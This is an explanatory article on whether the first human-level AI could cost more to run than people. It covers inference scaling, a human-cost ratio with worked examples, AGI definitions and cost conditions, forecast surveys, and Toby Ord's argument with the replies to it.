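# Whether the first human-level AI could be too expensive to run at scale

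## What it would mean for human-level AI to be too expensive to run

Human-level AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Every use of an AI model takes chips and electricity, and developers can often get better results by letting a model use more of both on a task. A company could therefore build a system that matches a skilled professional but costs more to run than the professional earns. Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive usually consider only capability, not the cost of running it.

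Researchers hold three main views on whether this will happen. One is that human-level AI will cost more than people at first. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reasons that each tenfold increase in the computing spent on a task may raise the cost of using the system by up to ten times, perhaps enough to lift it above a person's pay. An older view, which Ord also describes, is that human-level AI will cost far less than people from the start, so its owner could deploy it at a large profit and use the money to rent more chips and run more copies. Other researchers accept that the start may be costly but expect it to be brief. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI gives the example of a first AI system that can copy the web interface of a complex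 economic model for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the top of Epoch's estimated range, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

### Tokens, training and inference

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are small pieces of text, code or images. Many customers pay by the token. The Hindustan Times reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges this way and also offers individuals a fixed monthly subscription.

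The price of a token is a poor guide to the price of a finished piece of work. Business Standard, in *Tokens to usage*, reported in August 2026 that token prices had fallen drastically since early 2024 while companies' AI bills kept rising. Part of the reason is the move from chatbots to agents, models that work through a task in steps and use tools such as a search engine or a code editor. An agent can use 10 to 100 times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot, and its final output may account for only 5 to 15 per cent of them. Most of the rest go to reading documents and its own earlier steps.

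Training cost is the cost of making a model. The developer pays it once and can spread it over every later use, so a $1 billion training run adds $10 to the cost of each task if the model does 100 million tasks, and $1 if it does a billion. Inference cost is the cost of running the trained model, and it recurs with every task. Serving many users together saves a little, but the millionth task still needs roughly as much chip time as the first.

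The difference matters because developers can buy capability in either form. Ord's essay for Forethought offers a rule of thumb for the trade, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective scale-up = pre-training scale-up + 0.7 × inference scale-up

Pre-training is the main phase of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. By this rule, using 100 times more inference (two orders of magnitude) is equivalent to increasing pre-training by 1.4 orders of magnitude, or making the training run about 25 times larger. The developer would pay for the larger run once, whereas the user of the inference-heavy system pays 100 times as much for inference on each task. Ord warns against relying heavily on the formula, since extra inference helps far more with some tasks than with others.

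Inference scaling means using more computing per task to get better results. One way is to have the model reason for longer, writing out many intermediate steps before it answers. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a chart showing that 100 times more inference raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest from around 20% to around 80%. The other way is to run the model several times on one problem and choose among the answers. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, four attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time, but they use four times as much computing, and the developer still needs a way to recognise a correct answer. In its best-known demonstration, on a set of abstract puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used about 10,000 times as much computing as the company's smallest reasoning model.

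### The human-cost ratio

To compare an AI system with a person, one needs the cost of getting the task done, with the failures counted in. The human-cost ratio is

((c + v) / p) / (w × t)

where c is the cost of one attempt by the AI, v the cost of checking that attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, w the hourly wage of a person who could do the task and t the hours that person would need.

We divide by p to account for retries. The buyer always pays c + v for the first attempt, pays again with probability 1 − p if that attempt fails, pays a third time with probability (1 − p)², and so on. These expected payments add up to (c + v) / p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the simpler form c / p, the expected cost of one correct answer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, adds the cost of an expert's review.

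Suppose an AI's attempt at a task costs $200, checking it costs $20, and it has a 50% chance of success. A finished task then costs ($200 + $20) / 0.5 = $440 on average. A software engineer who is paid $120 an hour and needs two hours would cost $240. The human-cost ratio is 440 / 240, or about 1.83, so hiring the engineer is cheaper.

At a ratio of 1, the AI system has reached cost parity with people. In the example, this happens if the cost of an attempt falls from $200 to $100, or if the success rate rises from 50% to about 92% at the old price. Even a single attempt saves money on average only when the ratio is below 1. At the original cost and success rate, a buyer who tries the AI once and hands failures to the engineer pays $220 plus half of $240, or $340 on average, compared with $240 for going straight to the engineer. The affordability gap is the time between the first demonstration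 of a capability and cost parity. In Epoch AI's imagined case, the gap is one year if a person would build the interface for $5,000.

The ratio also shows when inference scaling pays for itself. If the buyer in the example doubles spending on reasoning from $200 to $400 an attempt, the cost of a finished task stays the same only if the success rate rises from 50% to about 95%. More reasoning is easier to justify when success is rare. A system that spends $200 on reasoning per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time costs $22,000 per success. If five times as much reasoning raises the success rate to 10%, the cost falls to $10,200.

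GDPval gives numbers for most of these quantities. Patwardhan and colleagues collected work tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare the models' work with the professionals' own, without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks they published, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents a task, which made it 474 times cheaper than the professional, ignoring quality. However, it beat the professional's work only 39% of the time, and once the researchers counted review and repeated attempts, it was 1.63 times cheaper, a human-cost ratio of about 0.61. The older GPT-4o cost about seven cents a task and won 12.5% of the time. Its ratio was about 1.9, meaning it cost nearly twice as much as a person, because an expert had to read so much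 bad work.

Stronger models have since replaced these ones from 2024 and 2025, but the cost of review still sets a minimum for the ratio. If it costs $86 for an expert to check each deliverable that a professional would produce for $361, the ratio cannot fall below 0.24, even if the model is free and flawless. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) does the same calculation with time instead of money and finds that review alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5 in this setting to 3.6 times.

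Patwardhan and colleagues' method was in some ways unfavorable to the models. They counted a model's work as a success only if it beat the professional's, although graders most often rated GPT-5's losing deliverables as acceptable but weaker. They also left out the cost of reviewing the professional's work, though offices routinely do such reviews.

The formula holds under three conditions that real work often breaks. One is that the buyer catches every failure. Lijo describes two analysts who use the same model to draft a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the figures, corrects two and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft without checking and finishes in six, but sends out two wrong figures. Lijo suggests calculating how long an error must take to fix before the tool stops saving time. A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra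 errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. A success rate of 50% over a set of tasks may mean that the model has an even chance at each one, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. In the second case retries waste money, and the cost per success is infinite for the tasks it never solves, which is how Erol and colleagues treat any problem a model cannot solve. The formula can also overestimate the cost, because people learn from a failed attempt and write better instructions for the next.

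Finally, a failure must do no harm beyond the wasted money. Experts judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues say their savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes. The worked example has on average one failure for each success, so if failures did an average of $100 of damage each, the cost of a finished task would rise to $540 and the ratio to 2.25.

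### Price, cost and the number of copies

People who call an AI system expensive may be referring to what customers pay, what the provider spends to serve them, or how much of the system the world's chips can run at once.

A provider's price can be far above its cost. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, so customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. A year earlier, it took in $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion, so price and cost were almost the same. If the $200 attempt in the example were a price with the 2026 margin in it, the provider's own cost would be about $29, and its human-cost ratio would be 0.41 on a task where its customers face 1.83. This is a rough illustration, because the margin is an average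 over all of Anthropic's products. The $29 also understates the provider's cost when chips are short. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded the computing it has, so it gives up sales when it uses chip time itself.

Human-level AI could be scarce even if each copy cost less than a person. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated in 2024 that those chips could run millions of copies at once. If each copy needed 100 times more inference than he assumed, the same chips could run only ten thousand copies instead of a million. Ten thousand copies working around the clock would matter a great deal to one company but would hardly affect a national labour market. Customers would also bid against one another for them, so the price could rise above human wages while the provider's cost stayed below.

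Large AI bills are weak evidence about whether human-level AI would be too expensive to run. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios, in *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026), that his team's computing cost far more than its employees. Axios also reported that Uber's technology chief had used up his 2026 AI budget by April. But comparing the cost of AI with the cost of human labor requires knowing how much work the computing did and how long people would have needed to do it, and the bills show neither. Tom's Hardware points out, in *Talent over tokens*, that Catanzaro's team builds AI models, so it is no guide to other workplaces. The same article cites Anthropic's estimate that a developer spends $13 on tokens per working day, which is less than an hour's pay for nearly any programmer in the United States.

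### Too expensive for which task

Whether a system is too expensive depends on the wage and hours of the human work it replaces, so the same system can be too expensive for one task and cheap for another. The published GDPval tasks range in value from $12.59 to $4,114, with a median of about $175. A system that costs $440 per task would be too expensive for more than three quarters of them, but much cheaper than human labour for the most valuable ones. The wage can decide this even when the hours are the same, since $440 for two hours' work is over seven times the pay of a clerk on $30 an hour but little more than a third of the pay of a lawyer on $600.

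The AI's own cost also varies with the task, sometimes more steeply than wages do. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated in December 2025 that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on software tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and about $120 per hour, roughly an engineer's rate, on tasks that take two hours. He cautions that the prices behind these figures were estimates and may be several times too high. Erol and colleagues found that the cheapest kind of model changes with the problem. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much as a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to add two-digit numbers. But on problems from a hard school mathematics contest, with a human expert on hand for whatever the model could not do economically, a solution cost $2.85 with o1 and $15.33 with the small model.

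The cost of checking an AI's work can also limit its use. In the model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), firms automate a task only when AI can do it for less than the wage, and they can verify the result only when checking costs less than they are willing to pay for safety. Software with good tests easily meets the second condition, but a legal opinion that another lawyer must read line by line may not, however little the draft cost.

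In the Forethought essay, Ord therefore advises asking, for each job, whether the first systems that do it better than people cost more or less than the wages for it. Even then, parity with wages is only a guide to what buyers will do, because a person may be unavailable or too slow. A company with a security hole in its payment system may well pay $440 to close it tonight, even if an engineer could do the work next week for $240.

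## Whether low cost belongs in the definition of human-level AI

Some definitions of human-level AI include low cost. Under those definitions the first human-level AI cannot be too expensive, because a system that costs more than the people it could replace does not yet count. Anyone who expects it to be expensive at first must be using a definition that covers capability alone. Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions, but the choice of definition also affects forecasts and at least one company's safety promises.

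### Definitions with and without a cost condition

Most of these definitions are of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with human-level ability across many kinds of task. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Here "economically valuable" describes the work, and the definition sets no limit on the system's cost. This leaves open whether a machine that does a lawyer's job slightly better for a hundred times the fee has outperformed the lawyer, though one could argue that it has not.

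Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale of "levels of AGI" in 2023. As *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) describes it, the scale grades a system on how well it performs compared with people and on the range of tasks it covers, not on price. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its scoring does include speed, one of the areas in which GPT-5 lost many points, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*.

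Cost appears in the best-known surveys of AI researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. Respondents were also instructed to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so they were estimating when such machines could be built, not when employers would buy them. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the same term for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, with no cost condition.

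The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts and skilled forecasters, sets a looser limit. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Its inference cost must be no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labor. On the published GDPval tasks, where a professional's work was worth $361 on average, a system could cost up to $1,805 per task and still qualify, about 2,400 times as much as GPT-5 cost. The limit covers only inference, so it leaves out the cost of having a person check the work.

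The ARC Prize foundation, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles and games, includes efficient learning in its definition of AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to learn anything a person can learn "as efficiently as a human can". The idea goes back to *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, who created the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates his definition as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve new problems for which nobody designed or trained it. Both versions apply efficiency to learning, so a system that picked up new skills quickly but cost a great deal to run might satisfy them.

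Suppose an AI system can do all the work that these definitions cover, but costs three times as much as human labor. It would count as AGI under the definitions of OpenAI and the Forecasting Research Institute, but not as high-level machine intelligence under AI Impacts' definition. If it cost twenty times as much as human labor, it would meet only OpenAI's definition.

### Reasons to include cost

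One reason to include a cost limit in the definition is that, with unlimited resources, exhaustive search can solve almost any problem whose answer can be checked. A simple program could generate every possible string of symbols and run an automatic proof checker on each one. It would eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one, without anything most people would call intelligence. However, an alphabet of 100 symbols allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, so in practice the program would never finish searching for a proof of that length.

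The search argument supports some limit on resources, but not one set at a person's wage. A definition that requires a system to complete the work already rules out a search that never ends. The harder cases are systems that finish at great expense, such as one that makes thousands of attempts at a $1,000 job and picks the best, at a total cost of $100,000. Whether that system is human-level depends on how much brute force the definition allows.

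In the first two versions of Chollet's test, the answer to a puzzle is a grid of up to 30 by 30 cells, each with one of ten values. The largest grid can be filled in 10⁹⁰⁰ ways, and the test-taker gets two attempts. This prevents blind guessing, but a system can still do heavy computation before it answers. Chollet and colleagues report that on one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version built to reason for longer, used 138,000. ARC Prize therefore tracks spending as well. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, on the grounds that true intelligence means solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources".

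The other reason to include cost is economic. The first AI Impacts paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), justified the cost condition by the profound social consequences that would follow if machines could do every task more cost-effectively than people. Capability alone would not have those consequences, because firms would keep their accountants if an AI that could do the job cost ten times an accountant's salary. Similarly, Chollet and colleagues say that existing AI could automate many problems, but at a higher cost than society is willing to pay. A government preparing for mass unemployment needs to know when human-level AI will be cheap, and a date for the first expensive demonstration would mislead it.

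### Reasons to leave cost out

The main objection to including cost is that capability is a fact about the system, whereas price depends on the market. Suppose an AI does a job for $100. By that definition, the AI is human-level in a country where people charge $240 for the job, but not in one where they charge $60. If its owner raises the price to $300, it stops being human-level in the first country too, although the software hasn't changed.

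An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI went further in this direction, The Decoder reported, citing The Information. It defined AGI as systems that could outperform people at most commercially valuable work and generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. Under that definition, identical systems from two companies could be classified differently because one company had more customers.

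The objection is weaker against a limit on resources. The number of tokens a system needs for a task, and the computing behind each token, depend on the system and how people run it, not on wages. The price of the task is these quantities multiplied by the price of chips and electricity, plus a profit. When margins are as wide as Anthropic's, the profit alone can change whether a system qualifies. A definition could therefore limit computing or energy without depending on prices, though someone would still have to choose the limit.

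The risks from human-level AI may also arrive before it is affordable. Suppose a system could break into a bank's network for $100,000, when a skilled criminal would do it for $10,000. It would exceed even the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit, but it would still be dangerous. A hostile government would weigh the $100,000 against what it could gain from the break-in, and could buy more computing far more easily than it could recruit more skilled criminals.

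Including low cost in the definition can also affect safety promises. OpenAI's charter says the company is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter has no cost condition, so success means the first capable system, however expensive it is. If AGI also had to be cheap, and a cheap version took two years to follow an expensive one, the trigger might not be met until about the day the expensive version first worked, when the race would already be over.

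It is more useful to define human-level AI by capability and to state separately the ratio of its cost to that of human labor. An economist can then ask when the ratio will fall below 1, and a safety researcher can ask what the system could do while the ratio is still 50. A definition that combines capability and cost leaves no term for the period when AI can match humans but costs more than they do.

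### Moves, dollars and energy

People who agree that efficiency matters can still disagree about how to measure it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must explore to learn the rules and the goal. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. For each level, it recorded the median number of moves among the players who completed it.

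OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure, Astra is more efficient than a typical person. The baseline was demanding because it left out everyone who failed to complete the level. Astra achieved this with a harness (the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts) that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests.

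ARC Prize counts actions to measure how much experience a player needs to understand a game. It had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and says brute-force approaches still need many more actions than people do. But the measure ignores thinking, so a player who considers each move for a second scores the same as one who considers each move for a year if they make the same moves. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote models of the games along with search and planning programs. Moves tried inside such programs do not count as actions in the game.

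In dollars, people cost less than Astra. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they attempted about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is $12.78 per attempt and $17.78 per completed game. The $17,332 spent on Astra's run would have paid for about 975 completed games. The test almost certainly has far fewer games than that, since ARC Prize counted only 167 cases, over two sets of games and six levels of reasoning effort, in which Astra solved a game with both harnesses, or about 28 per effort level. If the run covered 100 games, for example, its human-cost ratio would be nearly 10.

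ARC Prize suggests that the players' fee is not the best comparison, because most of it pays for their time and willingness to take part. It therefore also estimates the energy a player's brain uses. A brain running at 20 watts for 90 minutes uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours, which would cost 0.6 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or about 0.067 cents per game. By this measure people are far cheaper than Astra, whose run cost as much as the brain energy for about 26 million games.

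This comparison is lopsided because the price of the run covers chips, buildings and the provider's profit as well as electricity. A fair comparison would set the brain's energy against the electricity Astra used, but ARC Prize gives no figure for that. Astra would probably still use more, since the brain uses about 3.3 watt-hours per game, which a chip drawing 1,000 watts uses in 12 seconds. But the brain's energy use has little bearing on whether AI can compete with workers, because employers pay workers' wages, not the cost of the energy their brains use.

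Astra matches people on ARC-AGI-3 if efficiency is measured in moves, but falls well short if it is measured in money or, probably, energy. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, even though it beat people on moves. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### How a cost condition changes forecast dates

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 2047. These dates are for AI that costs at most five times as much as human labor, so the same capability could arrive earlier at a higher cost. Readers can easily miss this condition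 because a footnote in the survey article describes the question without mentioning cost.

Adding a condition to a definition can only delay the date or leave it unchanged. The size of the delay depends on how expensive the first system is and how fast its cost falls. If the human-cost ratio starts at R and costs fall by a factor of f each year, while wages stay the same, the time until the ratio reaches a limit k is

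delay in years = log(R / k) / log(f)

Suppose the first capable system costs 50 times as much as a person. If its cost falls tenfold a year, it meets the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times a person's cost after one year, and AI Impacts' limit of a person's cost after about 1.7 years. If its cost falls only threefold a year, it meets them after about 2.1 and 3.6 years. Including a cost limit in the definition could delay the arrival of human-level AI by decades only if the starting cost were very high and fell slowly. A system that started at 1,000 times a person's cost, with its cost halving every three years, would take about 23 years to reach the first limit and 30 to reach the second.

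Other differences in wording have moved survey dates by much more than a few years. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the combined date was 2116. The cost condition was the same in both questions, so it cannot explain the gap of almost 70 years. Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap, but they suggest that some respondents may have read the question about occupations as one about adoption, although they were instructed not to. In the newest survey, with answers from December 2024, the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article.

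Comparing different surveys therefore provides little evidence about the effect of cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is easier to meet than AI Impacts' in that it leaves out physical work, allows the AI to fall short on a tenth of tasks and permits five times the cost. Yet its experts' median date is 2050, compared with 2042 in AI Impacts' newest survey. The surveys had different respondents, the Institute's definition requires the AI to beat the 90th-percentile professional, and its forecast date depends on when most panelists will agree that AGI exists.

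A poll with no cost condition had a very different result. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news article, reports that the outlet Cybernews asked 103 researchers in October 2026 about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already exists. The lack of a cost condition may have contributed to this result, but requiring "a wide range" of tasks is also a much weaker condition than requiring "every task", and the sample was small.

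## The argument that the first human-level AI will cost more than people

In his February 2025 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argued that human-level AI could be expensive to run at first. He begins with how developers improve their models. Until 2024, they mainly used larger training runs. Each step from OpenAI's GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more computing for pre-training. Late in 2024, unnamed employees at leading companies told reporters that going well beyond the size of GPT-4 had brought only modest gains, possibly because good training text was running out. OpenAI had just shown with o1 that using more computing per answer could also raise scores.

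Using ten times as much computing for training raises a model's running cost less than using ten times as much for inference. A developer with ten times as much computing for training normally makes the model about 3.2 times larger and trains it on about 3.2 times as much text, since that mix uses the computing most efficiently. The cost of producing each token rises with the size of the model but not with the amount of text it learned from, so the better model costs about three times as much to run. Using ten times as much computing for inference makes every task cost ten times as much.

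Ord therefore expected that if larger training runs had taken AI to human level, the first such systems would have cost much less than human labor. If the last steps come from inference instead, he thinks the first systems might cost more than human labor, though he does not predict this. In that case, he adds, researchers could study the systems before they changed society.

### What the 0.7 rule implies for the price

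Ord's rule of thumb is that an order of magnitude more inference is worth about 0.7 orders of magnitude more pre-training. The 0.7 comes from two earlier studies, one of them on programs that play board games. They suggested that ten times more inference often improves performance as much as 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pre-training. By this rule, a developer would need 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, orders of magnitude more inference to make up for one missing order of magnitude of pre-training.

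A few months later Ord gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He supposed that AI would transform society at "GPT-6 level", meaning two more hundredfold steps of pre-training beyond GPT-4, not the product OpenAI later released under that name. If a system trained on that scale cost $1 an hour to do human-level work, he said, one that got the same gains from inference instead would cost $10,000 an hour.

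The rule gives a similar figure. Two steps of 100x each are four orders of magnitude, so the developer needs 4 / 0.7, or about 5.7, orders of magnitude of extra inference, which is roughly 520,000 times more. The smaller model is about 100 times cheaper to run per token, so its cost starts at one cent an hour instead of $1 and rises to about $5,200 an hour. The table repeats the calculation for the range of 0.5 to 1 and compares the results with an engineer who earns $120 an hour.

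| Orders of magnitude of pre-training that ten times more inference replaces | Extra inference needed | Cost per hour of work | Human-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | $100 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 520,000 times | $5,200 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 100 million times | $1,000,000 | 8,300 |

The estimates range from slightly cheaper than the engineer to thousands of times more expensive, so the rule cannot predict how expensive the first human-level AI would be. The lower rows also assume that more inference compute keeps improving performance far beyond the 10,000-fold range OpenAI demonstrated with o3.

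The Centre for the Governance of AI published a revised version in October 2025 as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). Ord kept the claim about cost almost word for word but softened much of what surrounds it. He dropped the formula and wrote that ten times more inference can be worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training, with gains that often level off after a few orders of magnitude. The essay had said that inference scaling would break rules based on the amount of computing used in training, while the revision says it would complicate them. Ord also moved the level at which pre-training might stall from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so inference would need to supply less of the remaining progress.

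The levelling off matters because the argument needs extra inference to keep improving performance all the way to human level. If the gains stop earlier, no amount of spending on inference produces human-level AI, and developers have to wait for better models. Ord told 80,000 Hours that companies cannot simply increase the amount of inference. When a model's reasoning becomes ten times longer, it tends to become incoherent unless the developer does a lot of further training to prevent this.

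### Reinforcement learning and the 10,000-fold claim

That further training is mostly reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt many problems with checkable answers, then adjusts it to make the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. Reinforcement learning adds to the cost of training, so if more of it could replace long reasoning, the cost of using the model could stay low. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that it is a poor substitute for long reasoning.

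Ord's main evidence is the second of two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In the first, 100 times more inference raised the score in a mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80%. In the second, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the score from about 33% to about 66%. The points in each chart lie on a fairly straight line when computing is on a logarithmic scale, and the line for reinforcement learning is almost exactly half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude of computing. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take 10,000 times more computing. The rounded percentages alone would give about 4,000, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

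Ord checked the pattern against later models. On another version of the contest, OpenAI's chart for o1 and o3 shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning grew 10,000-fold. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with roughly a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on two other tests. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because it fits the pattern only if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. Ord infers that it did, but OpenAI has not said so.

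Ord argues that reinforcement learning helped so much, despite its inefficiency, because developers started with very little of it. If it used 1% as much computing as pre-training, ten times more would raise the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the step between two GPT generations would need a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would take five years of the world's electricity production.

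He also found that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes only when the model reasons for longer. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model that Anthropic probably built it from. At the same length of reasoning, the new model was only a little better. Most of the gain came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times more reasoning. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training cost of this generation of models, while the longer reasoning multiplied the cost of using them by 30.

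### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI responded in February 2026 that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal-axis numbers OpenAI had removed. Outsiders also cannot see the training details that often change such slopes.

The complaint about the axes is the weakest of these, because Ord found a later version of the o1 charts in which OpenAI included the relative amounts of computing, and it confirms that both charts cover about a hundredfold range. The small number of data points is still a problem, and most of them come from one company's models on one kind of mathematics test.

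Epoch argues more convincingly that better methods can make reinforcement learning more efficient. It cites an experiment in which one training algorithm had more than twice the slope of another on comparable tests. Doubling the slope would be just enough to close the gap in the o1 charts, because reinforcement learning would then bring as much improvement per order of magnitude as inference. However, the experiment used far less computing than o1 or o3, so it shows that the slope can change, but not what it is for today's largest models. Epoch adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs, and that developers have probably improved their methods and practice problems since.

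Epoch accepts much of the rest of the argument. It agrees that, where a model can solve a task at all, more inference often seems a more efficient way to improve results than more reinforcement learning, and that harder tasks need longer outputs, which users pay for every time. On cost, it mainly disagrees about how long the expense will last, since it expects the price of a given capability to fall quickly. Ord had already told 80,000 Hours that human-level AI would not necessarily stay expensive. But he warned that costs will eventually stop falling, and that this could happen while the system is still too expensive for almost all tasks.

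### What Ord conceded in February 2026

The same month, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026) raised a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. A model may use more computing because it is taking on longer tasks, for which a person would also charge more. If an AI costs $3 to run on a task that takes a person one hour and $30 on one that takes ten hours, its cost has risen tenfold but is still the same fraction of the human cost. Greenblatt would count as inference scaling only the gains that come from spending more relative to the human cost. He suspected that most progress in 2025 did not come from inference scaling in this sense, though he illustrated the point with invented data.

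Ord replied that Greenblatt was "on to something" in separating a problematic kind of inference scaling from a fine kind, but doubted that Greenblatt had found the right way to tell them apart. This concession narrows the argument, because longer reasoning and larger bills bring AI closer to costing more than people only if spending rises faster than the value of the human work it replaces.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), an online discussion of his essays, Ord also clarified that he expects adding computing to remain important to AI progress, but perhaps half as important as it has been since 2020. He does not rule out that a new way of turning computing into capability could take over when the current ones run out. He also does not expect companies to rely on inference alone. He suggested that they might divide computing between pre-training, reinforcement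 learning and inference in a ratio of about 3:1:2, and that they would return to pre-training for whatever gains remain.

That mixture makes a costly start less likely than in the inference-only case in his first essay. If a developer gets half of the four missing orders of magnitude from pre-training, the rule requires only about 720 times more inference (2.9 orders of magnitude). In the earlier example, the cost would fall from $5,200 an hour to about $72, which is less than the engineer's pay.

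### What the argument needs, and whether the models of 2026 fit it

The first human-level AI would cost more than people for the reason Ord gives only if inference supplies a large share of the remaining progress and human level is far enough away to use up AI's present cost advantage. On OpenAI's GDPval tasks, GPT-5 cost 474 times less than the professionals, before counting review and failures. A developer could therefore use 474 times as much inference before the model cost as much as they did. By the 0.7 rule, that is worth a training run about 75 times larger, or slightly less than one GPT generation. If human-level performance on this work is closer than that, more inference could achieve it for less than human pay. If it is two generations away and inference has to cover the whole distance, the first system would cost far more than a person. Review and repeated attempts would reduce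 the margin, and it would run out sooner on tasks where inference helps less than the rule predicts.

Extra inference also has to help with most intellectual tasks. It helps most when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In his discussion with Tremlett, Ord warns that reinforcement learning also improves mainly the skills for which developers have checkable rewards, so test scores are now a weaker guide to other skills. A system might become superhuman at proofs through heavy reasoning and still write mediocre legal advice, however much is spent on running it.

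Finally, the argument assumes that developers will fail to transfer the gains from long reasoning into models that are cheap to run. One method is distillation, in which they train a cheaper model to imitate a costlier one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, did this repeatedly. It used its network thousands of times per move to search for better play, trained the network to predict the result, and then searched again with the improved network. Its final rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, and the lower rating is roughly that of a human professional. Ord thinks this could work for language models, but says that nobody had been seen to do it successfully by October 2025.

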